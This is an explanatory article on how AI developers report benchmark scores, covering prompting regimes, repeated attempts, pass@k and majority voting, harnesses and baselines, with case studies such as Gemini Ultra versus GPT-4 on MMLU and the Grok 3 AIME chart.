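# How developers present benchmark results in frontier model reports: axes, baselines and prompting regimes

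## What is a benchmark chart in a model release, and how is each number made?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. When a company releases a new language model, it tests the model on many benchmarks, often dozens, and publishes the scores in tables and charts next to those of older and rival models. Each score depends on both the model and decisions about how to run the test, and the company selling the model makes many of those decisions.

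### Where the scores appear

Here, "release report" means any document in which a developer presents a new model's results. The most widely seen kind is the launch post, a web page that is partly an advertisement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, includes demonstrations, customer quotations and prices along with nine tables of results and 17 footnotes. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put the main benchmark table in the post as an image and referred readers to the system card for a fuller set of tests.

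A system card is much longer and deals mainly with safety. The card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), runs past 200 pages, and roughly the first 165 cover risks, safeguards, alignment and the model's welfare. The capabilities chapter follows, with a summary table and then a passage on each benchmark. The table omits Fable 5.1's score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, which appears only in the later text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) focuses even more on safety, and most of its capability tests concern dangerous skills such as hacking. Cards can also change after publication. Nineteen days after releasing Astra's, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the test.

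A technical report takes the form of a research paper, and the fuller ones explain how the developer built and trained the model. Google also publishes a short methodology note. *Model Evaluation* (2026), the note for Gemini 3.5 Flash, states who ran the test and with what settings for most of the benchmarks in the results table. It is probably more useful than any launch post for someone who wants to know what a score means.

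### From a task to a percentage

DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, is a good example because its makers have published the whole procedure. OpenAI's September table lists GPT-6 Astra at 74.1% on version 1.1.

The first step in producing a benchmark number is choosing the tasks. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* contains 113 programming tasks. According to *MemTrace* (2026), a paper about memory for coding agents, they come from 91 code repositories, and 103 of them are in TypeScript, Python or Go. JavaScript and Rust have five each, so a DeepSWE score is very weak evidence of how well a model writes Rust. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the tasks are original and that nobody has merged the solutions into the public projects, which makes it less likely that a model saw the answers in training. Developers sometimes remove tasks from a benchmark before using it.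 On ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because the original programs did badly on their own tests. That seems sensible, but the resulting score isn't directly comparable with one over all 200.

The next step is the prompt, the text that the model receives. Each DeepSWE task, for example, has a file of instructions. The prompting regime is the way a tester puts the questions. In a zero-shot test the model gets the question with no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt includes some solved examples first ("5-shot" means five). The tester may also ask for a chain of thought, reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. With coding agents, a few sentences of general advice can also affect the score. The benchmark FrontierCode penalises edits outside the scope of the task. OpenAI ran Astra on it with an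 added message that told the model, among other things, to avoid unrelated cleanup, and stated that it had not optimised the message for the test. Anthropic had found that a short instruction of this kind recovered most of the tasks that Claude Opus 5 was losing at high effort, but published Opus 5's scores without it. In OpenAI's table the two models score 53.3% and 53.4% on FrontierCode's main set.

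The tester also sets the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model computes before it answers. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a page that tracks scores and their settings, records that Opus 5 scored 57.7% at low effort and 68.8% at maximum in Anthropic's own runs. More effort does not always help. On FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. OpenAI's table lists "the maximum at any effort" for every model.

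A language model only produces text, so a programming test needs software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. This software is called the harness, and it also sets the model's tools, memory and limits during the test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the "agent harness", which lets the model act, from the "evaluation harness", which hands out tasks and collects grades, but release reports generally use "harness" for both. Datacurve's public leaderboard runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately bare harness. The team behind SWE-bench, an older coding benchmark, describes mini-SWE-agent as a simple loop with a command line and no special tools. Even with a harness this simple, the team warns that scores from its first and second major versions may not be comparable, because the second changed how the model issues commands.

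Once the model has finished, a grader decides whether the work passes. A grader can be a program, another AI model or a person. DeepSWE's grader is a program that applies the model's code changes to a clean copy of the project and runs hidden tests, which the attempt either passes or fails. Datacurve says that the tests accept any solution that behaves correctly, however the model wrote it. Anthropic disagrees, at least in part, because its staff found that some of Fable 5.1's solutions failed for checking inputs more strictly than the task required. Both accounts could be true, since raising an error is also behaviour, and vague instructions can leave it unclear whether an error is correct. Anthropic does not say how many tasks this affected, so outsiders can't tell how much it lowered Fable 5.1's score.

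Models do not give the same answer every time, so testers run each task more than once and combine the results. On the DeepSWE leaderboard, each model attempts the full set of 113 tasks four times, and the score is the share of those 452 attempts that pass. For example, 335 passes give 74.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8%, which no whole number of passes out of 452 rounds to. But 333 passes out of 451 do round to 73.8%, which would fit the leaderboard's rule that an attempt is removed from the count if the provider's servers fail, but counts as a failure if the model runs out of time.

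This way of scoring is called pass@1. Under pass@k, a task counts as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, which can only raise the score. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering compiled software, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at pass@1 and 99.2% at pass@4. Anthropic also describes a stricter measure, pass^k, under which all k attempts must succeed; a model that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds three times in a row about 42% of the time. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models, uses pass^5 for one benchmark and pass@1 for another, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Under majority vote, or cons@N, the model answers N times and the tester scores its most frequent answer.

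Last, the developer puts the score beside baselines, which are scores shown for comparison. A baseline can come from an earlier model, a rival model or human test-takers. Some are self-reported, meaning the model's own developer measured and published them, and others are third-party, meaning somebody else measured them. Epoch AI has rerun GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to check developers' self-reported scores. In a like-for-like comparison, all models take the test under the same conditions, so a developer may have to test a competitor's model itself. For the FrontierBench benchmark, Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness and on the same kind of servers as its own models, and got 37.5%. The benchmark's maintainers had measured 34.4% with OpenAI's harness, Codex.

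### Reading the DeepSWE row

Here is OpenAI's row rearranged with one model per line, in OpenAI's order. The first two models are OpenAI's, the Claude models are Anthropic's and Gemini is Google's.

| Model | Score on DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% |

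Astra scores highest, 0.3 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Opus 5 just behind Gemini. Each of the 113 tasks is worth about 0.9 points, so Astra's lead over Gemini is about a third of a task per run, which could be noise. Fable 5.1 scores lower than its predecessor, Fable 5. The grading problem that Anthropic described may or may not explain the drop.

OpenAI introduces its coding results by claiming that Astra is the best model for software engineering to date. This row barely supports that claim. Astra leads in three of the coding table's six rows, and one of those is an internal OpenAI test that outsiders cannot repeat. Fable 5 is ahead on both versions of FrontierCode, by 0.4 and 0.2 points, and Opus 5 is ahead on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis. A fair reading is that Astra is among the best three or so, with a clear lead over its own predecessor on some tests.

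The row has no footnote, and OpenAI doesn't state the harness, the number of attempts, or the effort setting at which each model reached its maximum. LLM Reference lists the same 74.1% as a leaderboard result at "Extra High" effort, which suggests where the figure came from. The 67.4% for Fable 5.1 equals Anthropic's own average over five runs, not four. The row also omits cost, which the leaderboard records. By mid-October the row was out of date, as Meta had reported 79.0% for its Muse Wonder model and Google 77.9% for Gemini 4 Argon.

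### Bold type, dashes and footnotes

Many tables put the best score in each row in bold, and Anthropic states this rule under its summary tables. The best score is bold whether it leads by 0.1 or by 30, and even if it came from a favourable setup.

A dash means a score is missing, and the reasons vary. OpenAI reports no scores for the Fable models on three biology and chemistry benchmarks because, according to a footnote, the models refuse most of the questions. In other places a dash may only mean that the developer who made the table did not have a score or did not use an existing one. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 table has a dash for Fable 5.1 on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, while OpenAI's table lists 30.4%. OpenAI notes in a footnote that this score comes from Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with fewer safeguards.

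Footnotes can matter as much as the numbers. On OpenAI's test of exploits for recent browser flaws, Astra scores 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, a ratio of seven to one. According to a footnote, Sol's figure is an artefact of a limit on the number of turns, and the model scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits, which makes the ratio a bit over three to one. Astra is far ahead either way, but a reader who skips the footnote will come away with a ratio about twice as large.

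Rows can also differ in their units. Google's Gemini 4 table has percentages for most benchmarks, index points for one, and a bank balance in dollars for Vending-Bench 2, a simulated business.

### Percentage points and percent

Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. Astra's 74.1% is 6.7 points above Fable 5.1's 67.4%. It is also 9.9% higher, because 6.7 is 9.9% of 67.4. Astra fails 25.9% of the time and Fable 5.1 fails 32.6%, so Astra has about 21% fewer failures. All three comparisons are correct, but marketing tends to favor the last because it gives the largest figure.

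Percentage points are the safest default, since readers can check them against the table, but they don't show that the same gain eliminates a larger share of failures near the top of a scale. Astra leads Sol by 1.4 points on both DeepSWE and GPQA Diamond. That means about 5% fewer failures than Sol on DeepSWE and about 26% fewer on GPQA Diamond, where Astra scores 96.0% and Sol scores 94.6%. So few failures remain on GPQA Diamond, though, that a handful of questions determines the 26% figure.

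### Choices that can change the order

Whoever makes a row like this one chooses the prompt, reasoning effort, number of attempts and harness, as well as which rivals and benchmarks to print and whose measurements to use for the rivals. Any of these choices can reorder the models. For example, OpenAI prints 73.7% for Opus 5 on DeepSWE, which puts it third of six. Anthropic's own card for Opus 5 gives 68.8% on the same version of the benchmark, which would put it fifth, behind both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. If the row becomes a chart, the range of the axis affects how large the gaps look, and leaving out the margin of error can make a tie look like a ranking.

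## Was the model shown worked examples, and does the report say so?

Almost every cell in a table of benchmark results used to have a label, such as "5-shot" or "0-shot", giving the number of worked examples in the prompt. Changing that number can raise or lower a model's score by several points, and the size of the change varies between models. In December 2023, the ranking of the two strongest language models depended on how many examples were used.

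### One question in four forms

The table below puts an invented multiple-choice question into the forms that testers have used most.

| Prompting regime | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. How many minutes does the journey take? (A) 75 (B) 85 (C) 95 (D) 155. Answer: |
| Few-shot (here 1-shot) | A film starts at 7:50 and ends at 9:10. How many minutes does it last? (A) 60 (B) 70 (C) 80 (D) 120. Answer: C. Then the train question, as above. |
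| Few-shot with chain of thought | The film question, followed by its working: 10 minutes to 8:00, 60 more to 9:00 and 10 more to 9:10 make 80. Answer: C. Then the train question. |
| Zero-shot with chain of thought | The train question, followed by "Let's think step by step." |

A 5-shot prompt would have four more solved questions like the film one. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021, since updated), a textbook, credits the third form to Wei and colleagues (2022) and the fourth to Kojima and colleagues. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same in all four. The examples are only text the model reads before it answers.

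Without a chain of thought, the model doesn't need to write anything. The tester can compare the probabilities it assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next word and take the highest. With a chain of thought, the model has to write its reasoning, and a program then looks for the final letter. The choice between these methods changes which model looks stronger, according to *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), which cites a 2023 study by Robinson and Wingate.

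### How 5-shot became the custom

The vocabulary comes from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the model with no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), and as many as would fit into its input, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). They plotted a separate curve for each, averaged over 42 benchmarks, and the gaps between the curves often widened as the models got bigger. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

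Few-shot prompting gave the best results, but Brown and colleagues thought that one-shot, or sometimes even zero-shot, was the fairest comparison with people, who often get a task with a single example or just an instruction. They also noted that a zero-shot instruction can leave the format of the answer unclear. For example, someone who asks for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash hasn't said which columns it should have.

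A few months later, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test now known as MMLU. It has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, with five questions per subject set aside as fixed worked examples. The largest GPT-3 scored about 37.7% zero-shot and 43.9% with the examples; guessing would give 25%. The fixed set of five is probably why 5-shot became the custom for MMLU. When Google compiled its rivals' MMLU scores in late 2023, it had 5-shot figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Grok 1.

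### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023. Its web page for them showed three MMLU scores together: 90.0% for Gemini Ultra (the largest model), 89.8% for human experts, and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The GPT-4 score had the label "5-shot* (reported)", and the asterisk led to a note that evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques". A comparison table further down the page repeated 90% and 86.4% with no labels.

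Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), contains the four numbers that a like-for-like comparison needs.

| Prompting regime on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4, by 2.7 points |
| 32 chains of thought (CoT@32) | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra, by 2.75 points |

The 86.4% is the score that OpenAI had reported. Google measured the other three, using OpenAI's public interface for GPT-4.

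GPT-4 leads in the top row and Gemini Ultra in the bottom row, by almost the same margin. Google's headline compared Ultra's score from the bottom row with GPT-4's from the top. This gave Ultra a 3.6-point lead, of which about 0.9 points came from using GPT-4's score with the simpler prompt. The claim that Ultra was the first model to beat human experts also depends on the bottom row, because Ultra's 5-shot score is 6.1 points below the experts' 89.8%. The expert figure is itself an estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues, based partly on educated guesses.

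"CoT@32" sounds like a plain majority vote over 32 answers, but Google's team had devised something more complicated, which it called uncertainty-routed chain of thought:

1. The model answers the question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. If the share of the most common answer is above a set threshold, that answer counts.
3. Otherwise the tester ignores all 32 and uses the "greedy" answer, the one that the model rates most likely when it answers straight away with no written reasoning.

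If the threshold were 60% and 22 of the 32 chains (69%) ended in B, the answer would be B. If only 14 did, the greedy answer would count instead, even if it was D. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using validation questions that are not part of the test.

Most of Ultra's gain came from routing. Ultra scored 84.0% with greedy answers, 85.0% with a plain vote over 32 chains, and 90.0% with routing. GPT-4 scored 84.2% with greedy answers and 87.3% with either a plain vote or routing. If Google had used only the plain vote, GPT-4 would have led by about 2.3 points.

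Ultra's three scores roughly explain why routing helped it so much. Routing differs from the plain vote only on questions where the chains disagreed, and using the greedy answers there added 5 points. It differs from greedy answering only where the chains agreed, and using the written reasoning there added 6 points. The plain vote therefore scored only 1 point above greedy answering, because reasoning aloud lost Ultra almost as many points on the first group of questions as it gained on the second. It isn't obvious why GPT-4 had no similar weakness.

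The method itself seems legitimate. Google tuned the threshold on separate questions, used the same method on GPT-4, and published a breakdown showing how much better it suits Ultra. But a team that develops a prompting method alongside its own model is likely to end up with one that suits that model, even unintentionally.

The Decoder, a technology news site, soon pointed out that Ultra beat GPT-4 under only one of the two methods, the more complex one. The site called Google's messaging "somewhat misleading" in *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks*. That seems a fair description of Google's headline claim, although Google did print the note, and the table in its report names the regime in nearly every cell. A later Google DeepMind product page, *Gemini Ultra*, still calls Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU and gives no prompting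 regime.

### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, answered on 12 December with *Steering at the Frontier* (2023). Its researchers had recently published a prompting method called Medprompt in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). With Medprompt, GPT-4 got the best results to date on all nine datasets of a medical benchmark suite, and made 27% fewer errors on one of them, MedQA, than the best specialised system. The training site DAIR.AI lists three parts of the method in its summary *Medprompt*. For each test question, the software picks the most similar solved questions as examples, and GPT-4 writes the reasoning for them. The software then asks the test question several times with the answer options in a different order, so that a bias towards a particular option cancels out.

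Microsoft then applied Medprompt to MMLU, where GPT-4 had scored 86.4% with 5-shot prompting. Medprompt raised the score to 89.1% with five calls to the model and to 89.56% with 20. Medprompt+, which mixes in simpler prompts and uses the model's confidence in each candidate answer to choose between them, reached 90.10%. That is 0.06 points above Gemini Ultra's 90.04%, or about eight of the test's 14,079 questions.

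This comparison wasn't like for like either, because Microsoft extended its prompting method until GPT-4 came out ahead and took Ultra's score from Google's report. Medprompt+ also needed confidence scores that OpenAI's public interface did not yet provide, so most outsiders could not have repeated the result at the time. But Microsoft's reply did show how much the MMLU comparison depended on prompting. Counting Google's greedy measurement, GPT-4's published scores ranged from 84.2% to 90.10%, a wider spread than the gap between the two models in Google's headline comparison.

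Microsoft's results on other benchmarks are more of a problem for Google, because Microsoft used simple prompts for most of them. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Microsoft measured GPT-4 at 68.42% with no worked examples, against Ultra's 53.2%. Google had measured GPT-4 at 52.9% with four examples. Removing four examples is very unlikely to explain the 15-point difference. A newer version of GPT-4 or differently worded instructions seem likelier explanations, but readers can't tell which from either company's table.

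### When only the wording changes

Other researchers have changed much less than the testers in these cases did. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words and worked examples the same and varied only the formatting: capital letters, spacing, the separator after a word like "Passage", and whether the options had numerals or letters. They sampled 10 plausible formats for each of 53 tasks. The median gap between a model's best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted with bigger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. For GPT-3.5, the only OpenAI model in the study, the median gap was 6.4 points in a search over 320 formats.

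The format also affected which model scored higher, and a format that suited one model often did not suit another. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that a different format would reverse their order by at least two points. Both results were statistically significant in 76% of those reversals, so a tester who tried only one format would have had a convincing result whichever format they chose.

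All of those models are now several generations old. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on six newer ones. The baseline was the common zero-shot configuration of HELM, a Stanford benchmarking framework, with no chain of thought. The study compared it with four other methods: a lightly restructured version of the same prompt, a version that asks for a chain of thought, and two automatic optimisers that search for good examples, one of which also rewrites the instructions. Using the best method for each model raised scores by about 6 points on average and changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks.

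In their tests on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, OpenAI's o3 Mini led Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% at baseline, but Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4% with the best prompts. The margins of error are around 3 points, so this reversal could be due to chance. On MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations, o3 Mini led by 34.0% to 21.0% at baseline, a gap far larger than the margin of error. When the prompt asked for a chain of thought, Claude scored 35.3% and o3 Mini 34.2%.

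This is probably because o3 Mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering without being asked, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as configured here, did not. The baseline results therefore compared a model that reasoned with one that didn't, although both received the same prompt. Reasoning also accounted for most of the average gain. Restructuring the prompt raised the average across all models and benchmarks from 60.5% to 61.4%, and asking for a chain of thought raised it to 66.2%. The optimisers then added almost nothing.

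Small changes to a prompt still matter, though how much depends on which models are being ranked. *Brittlebench* (2026) ran six open-weight models on each test before and after a small change to the prompt, such as typos or added quotation marks and blank lines. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, counting even a swap between two neighbouring models. Rankings were somewhat steadier when the prompt included worked examples.

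*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that the prompt affected scores much less than the choice of model. It tested fifteen models with three prompts each, from generic to specific. A typical model's overall score differed by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Models in the middle of the table often changed places, but the strong and weak groups stayed apart under all three prompts.

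The two results are compatible, because a change of prompt is unlikely to lift a weak model above a strong one but can easily reorder models that are two or three points apart. Release reports mostly compare models that are that close. *There Is No Neutral Harness* gives another reason to expect this reordering. Researchers can shrink a benchmark to about a hundred questions that reproduce the scores and ranks of the full set, and these informative questions turn out to be the ones whose results change with the test's configuration.

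When an AI model does the grading, its prompt also matters. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge's instructions and left the answers unchanged. When the judge had to mark answers to reading questions as correct or not, the agreement between rankings from different wordings was only 0.18 on Kendall's tau. This means that two wordings put a pair of models in the same order about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. Rankings were more stable on other grading tasks. Each ranking used only 100 samples per task, so some of the variation is presumably noise.

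### What reports state now

Reasoning models have made worked examples less useful. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) followed up the Medprompt study by testing o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which already did much of what Medprompt had prompted GPT-4 to do. Without special prompting, o1-preview mostly did much better on medical benchmarks than GPT-4 with Medprompt, and adding worked examples made its results worse.

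Developers now use few-shot prompting mainly to test base models. These models have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so examples are the most natural way to show them what an answer looks like. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report of the Chinese company StepFun, lists in its appendix the number of examples used for nearly every test. The base model got five on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, eight on GSM8K (school mathematics), four on MATH, ten on HellaSwag (common sense) and three on HumanEval (programming).

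The prompts StepFun prints for the finished model contain an instruction and a question but no worked examples. MMLU-Pro and GPQA appear in both the base-model and finished-model halves of the appendix, so comparing the two models' scores on them would mean comparing 5-shot with zero-shot results. StepFun also reports removing a stray space in front of the correct option in 470 of MMLU-Pro's 12,102 questions, which a model could in principle have used as a clue.

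OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra is much less specific. None of its result tables gives a number of shots, so zero-shot is only a sensible guess for a row like GPQA Diamond. The labels describe other settings, such as "no tools" or "w/ tools", and the general note on settings covers only reasoning effort. That is partly reasonable, since tool access and reasoning effort now matter more than worked examples. But the post also omits the wording of the prompts, which still matters for agents.

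The exception is footnote 8, which prints the whole message that OpenAI added for Astra on FrontierCode. In it, OpenAI told Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup, create new test files only where necessary, reuse existing utilities, read the repository's instructions and follow its conventions. The last line was "The goal is clean, mergeable code." OpenAI said the message resembles part of the one Astra receives in Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

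Only Astra's two FrontierCode scores carry that footnote, so GPT-5.6 Sol and the Claude models apparently ran without the message. On the main set, Astra scored 53.3% and Sol 47.5%. Some of that 5.8-point gap may come from the message, and Anthropic's experience with a similar instruction for Claude Opus 5 makes this more plausible. OpenAI published no run of Astra without the message. The company says it did not optimise the message for the test, and that may well be true, but advice to keep changes small is still useful on a benchmark that penalises sprawling ones.

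OpenAI deserves credit for printing the text, because otherwise nobody outside could have raised the question. An added instruction can also be harmless. In τ²-Bench, a test of customer service, another AI model plays the customer. Because that model sometimes ended the conversation wrongly, StepFun added a general instruction to its prompt, as Anthropic had done earlier with Claude Opus 4.5. That looks more like fixing the test than helping the model being tested.

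### One prompt for everyone, or the best for each?

The argument for a single fixed prompt is mostly about trust. It takes little compute, anyone can repeat it, and a developer can't tune it in favour of its own model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines, on a public leaderboard that lets each contributor choose its own prompts. When the researchers gave one model its best prompt and left every other model on the default, the ranking changed by a meaningful amount. A developer acting in good faith will produce the same distortion if it works hard on the prompt for its own model and uses the default for the rest.

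A fixed prompt isn't neutral. Sclar and colleagues found that formats suit different models differently, and the MedCalc-Bench result shows that a shared prompt can fail to prompt one model to do something that another does by default. Serious users also adjust their prompts. Testing a model with instructions that happen to suit a competitor gives the wrong answer about what it can do.

Choosing every model's prompt by the same procedure, and letting the prompts differ, seems more promising than either position as it stands. Aali and colleagues did something close to this. They gave every model the same two optimisers with the same number of trials, and kept the test questions out of the search. But they chose each model's "best prompt" by its score on the test itself, which inflates every model's score a little. A stricter version would choose the prompt on separate questions, as Google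 did with its threshold. Sclar and colleagues proposed a simpler method, reporting the range of scores over a sample of plausible formats. Searching for prompts would cost much more on benchmarks like DeepSWE, where a single attempt is a whole programming task.

An easier option for release reports, which needs no agreement on method, is to give scores under both prompting regimes. Google's 2023 report did this for both models, and anyone who read that far could see that their order reversed. For FrontierCode, this would have meant running Astra, Sol and the Claude models with and without the added message.

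## How many attempts and how much computation stand behind a score?

Once the prompt is fixed, the tester must still decide how many times the model may try each question, how long it may work, and which of its answers counts. In 2024 OpenAI reported scores of 74%, 83% and 93% for one model on the same exam. The scores differed only in how many answers the model produced and how OpenAI chose among them. Charts from other model launches have shown scores obtained in these different ways side by side.

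### Five answers to one problem

Suppose the right answer to a competition problem is 91, and a model that tries it five times answers 84, 91, 84, 17 and 84. Its score depends on how the report counts the five attempts.

| Scoring rule | What counts | Score on this problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt (pass@1) | Each answer separately, then the average | 20% |
| pass@5 | Any right answer among the five | 100% |
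| Majority vote (cons@5) | The most common answer, 84 | 0% |
| Selection by a scoring model | The answer that a second model rates highest | 100% if it picks 91, otherwise 0% |

Only someone with the answer key can apply pass@5. A user who asks a chatbot the same question five times may get three different numbers and not know which to trust. Pass@5 is more realistic for tasks where success is easy to see, since a programmer can run the tests and a hacker can see whether the break-in worked. Majority voting and selection by a scoring model need no answer key, so a company could build either into a product. Google's routed vote over 32 answers for Gemini was an elaborate form of majority voting.

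If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.6, five attempts give 99%. A majority vote gains much less. If there are only two possible answers and N is odd, the vote is right when more than half of the answers are right:

P(vote is right) = the sum, for i from (N + 1)/2 to N, of C(N, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(N − i)

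Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of N. With p = 0.6 and five votes, the chance of exactly three right answers is 0.346, of four 0.259 and of five 0.078, for a total of 0.68. With 65 votes the total is about 0.95. Voting makes the model's more likely answer win more often, so with p = 0.4 five votes lower the score to 0.32.

Real questions usually have more than two possible answers, so the right one can win with far less than half of the votes if the other votes are split among many wrong answers. Voting therefore suits the AIME, a 15-question American exam for strong high-school mathematicians, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

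### Four attempts on SRE-Bench

The first formula rarely holds for language models. SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test in the GPT-6 Astra launch post, makes this easy to check because OpenAI published scores for both one attempt and four.

| Model | One attempt | Within four attempts | Formula's prediction for four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96.2% |

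Three more attempts raised Sol's score by about 13 points. The formula predicts a gain of 40 because it assumes that Sol has a 55.9% chance of solving each task. But a model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and repetition only helps with the tasks in between. If Sol always solved the same 55.9% of tasks and always failed the rest, its score within four attempts would still be 55.9%.

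Sol's scores of 56% with one attempt and 69% with four would fit a model that can solve 69% of the tasks, succeeds on those 81% of the time, and never solves the others. By the same calculation, Astra can solve 99% of the tasks and succeeds on those 89% of the time. Other splits would fit too, but this one suggests that Astra's lead comes mostly from tasks that Sol can't do at all.

Clustering also means that a reader can't calculate the single-attempt score from pass@k. The formula would turn Sol's four-attempt score of 68.7% into a single-attempt score of about 25%, less than half the real one. OpenAI put the single-attempt scores in its results table and mentioned the four-attempt scores in the text, which seems like the right choice.

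### Shaded bars

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's launch post for o1, reports three scores for the model on the 2024 AIME papers. o1 averaged 74% with a single answer per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 answers, and 93% when OpenAI took the best of 1,000 answers as ranked by a learned scoring function. OpenAI's bar chart showed the single-answer score as a solid bar and the 64-answer vote as a shaded extension, and the caption explained both.

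The post also gives an example of how much a scoring model can add. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit 50 solutions per problem. The model wrote many more than 50, and a selection procedure chose which to submit. It scored 213 points, and OpenAI estimated that submitting 50 at random would have earned 156.

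Voting changed the order of two of OpenAI's own models in the same post. These are the results on GPQA Diamond:

| Scoring rule | o1-preview | o1 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 73.3% | 77.3% | o1, by 4.0 points |
| cons@64 | 78.3% | 78.0% | o1-preview, by 0.3 points |

The lower row is effectively a tie, but a four-point lead disappeared. Voting slightly lowered o1's score on the biology questions, from 69.2% to 68.4%, which can happen when a model's most common answer is wrong.

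OpenAI explained the shading once, in a caption, and many readers missed it. The AI newsletter Interconnects pointed this out in December 2024, when OpenAI previewed its next model, o3. The first version of Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) also mislabeled majority voting as "pass@", which the writer later corrected. One of o3's headline results, a rating of 2727 on the competitive programming site Codeforces, came from a vote over an undisclosed number of answers.

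The o3 scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, are easier to interpret because ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published the number of samples. o3 scored 76% with six samples per puzzle and 87% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computation. Interconnects inferred that the final answer was chosen by majority vote among the samples, and doubted that ordinary subscribers would get that much computation for a long time.

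The most readable kind of label puts both numbers in the sentence, as OpenAI did in 2025. It reported that o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored "99.5% pass@1 (100% consensus@8)" on the 2025 AIME with access to Python. It advised against comparing these scores with those of models without tools.

### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 3 with bar charts in the same two-tone style. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported a score of 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, which students had sat days earlier, "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The main rival was OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort. Data Phoenix, a technology news site, collected the scores.

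| Model, on AIME 2025 | One attempt | Majority vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6% | none shown |

Judged by the tops of the bars, Grok 3 leads o3-mini by 6.7 points. On a single attempt, o3-mini leads Grok 3 by 9.3 points and Grok 3 mini by 4.6. Grok 3 also leads Grok 3 mini at the tops of the bars but trails it on a single attempt.

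The o3-mini score came from *MathArena* (2025), an independent project that tests models on new mathematics competitions before the problems can leak into training data. It runs each model four times on each problem and reports the share of correct attempts. Its score for Grok 3 mini, 81.67%, almost matches the one xAI published for a single attempt. Vals AI, another independent tester, averaged eight single-attempt runs on each of the 2024 and 2025 exams and got 86.5% for o3-mini. The single-attempt column therefore looks reliable.

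In posts on 20 February that LatestLY reproduced, Boris Power of OpenAI accused the Grok team of cheating in its evaluations and wrote that o3-mini was better than Grok 3 in every evaluation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used."

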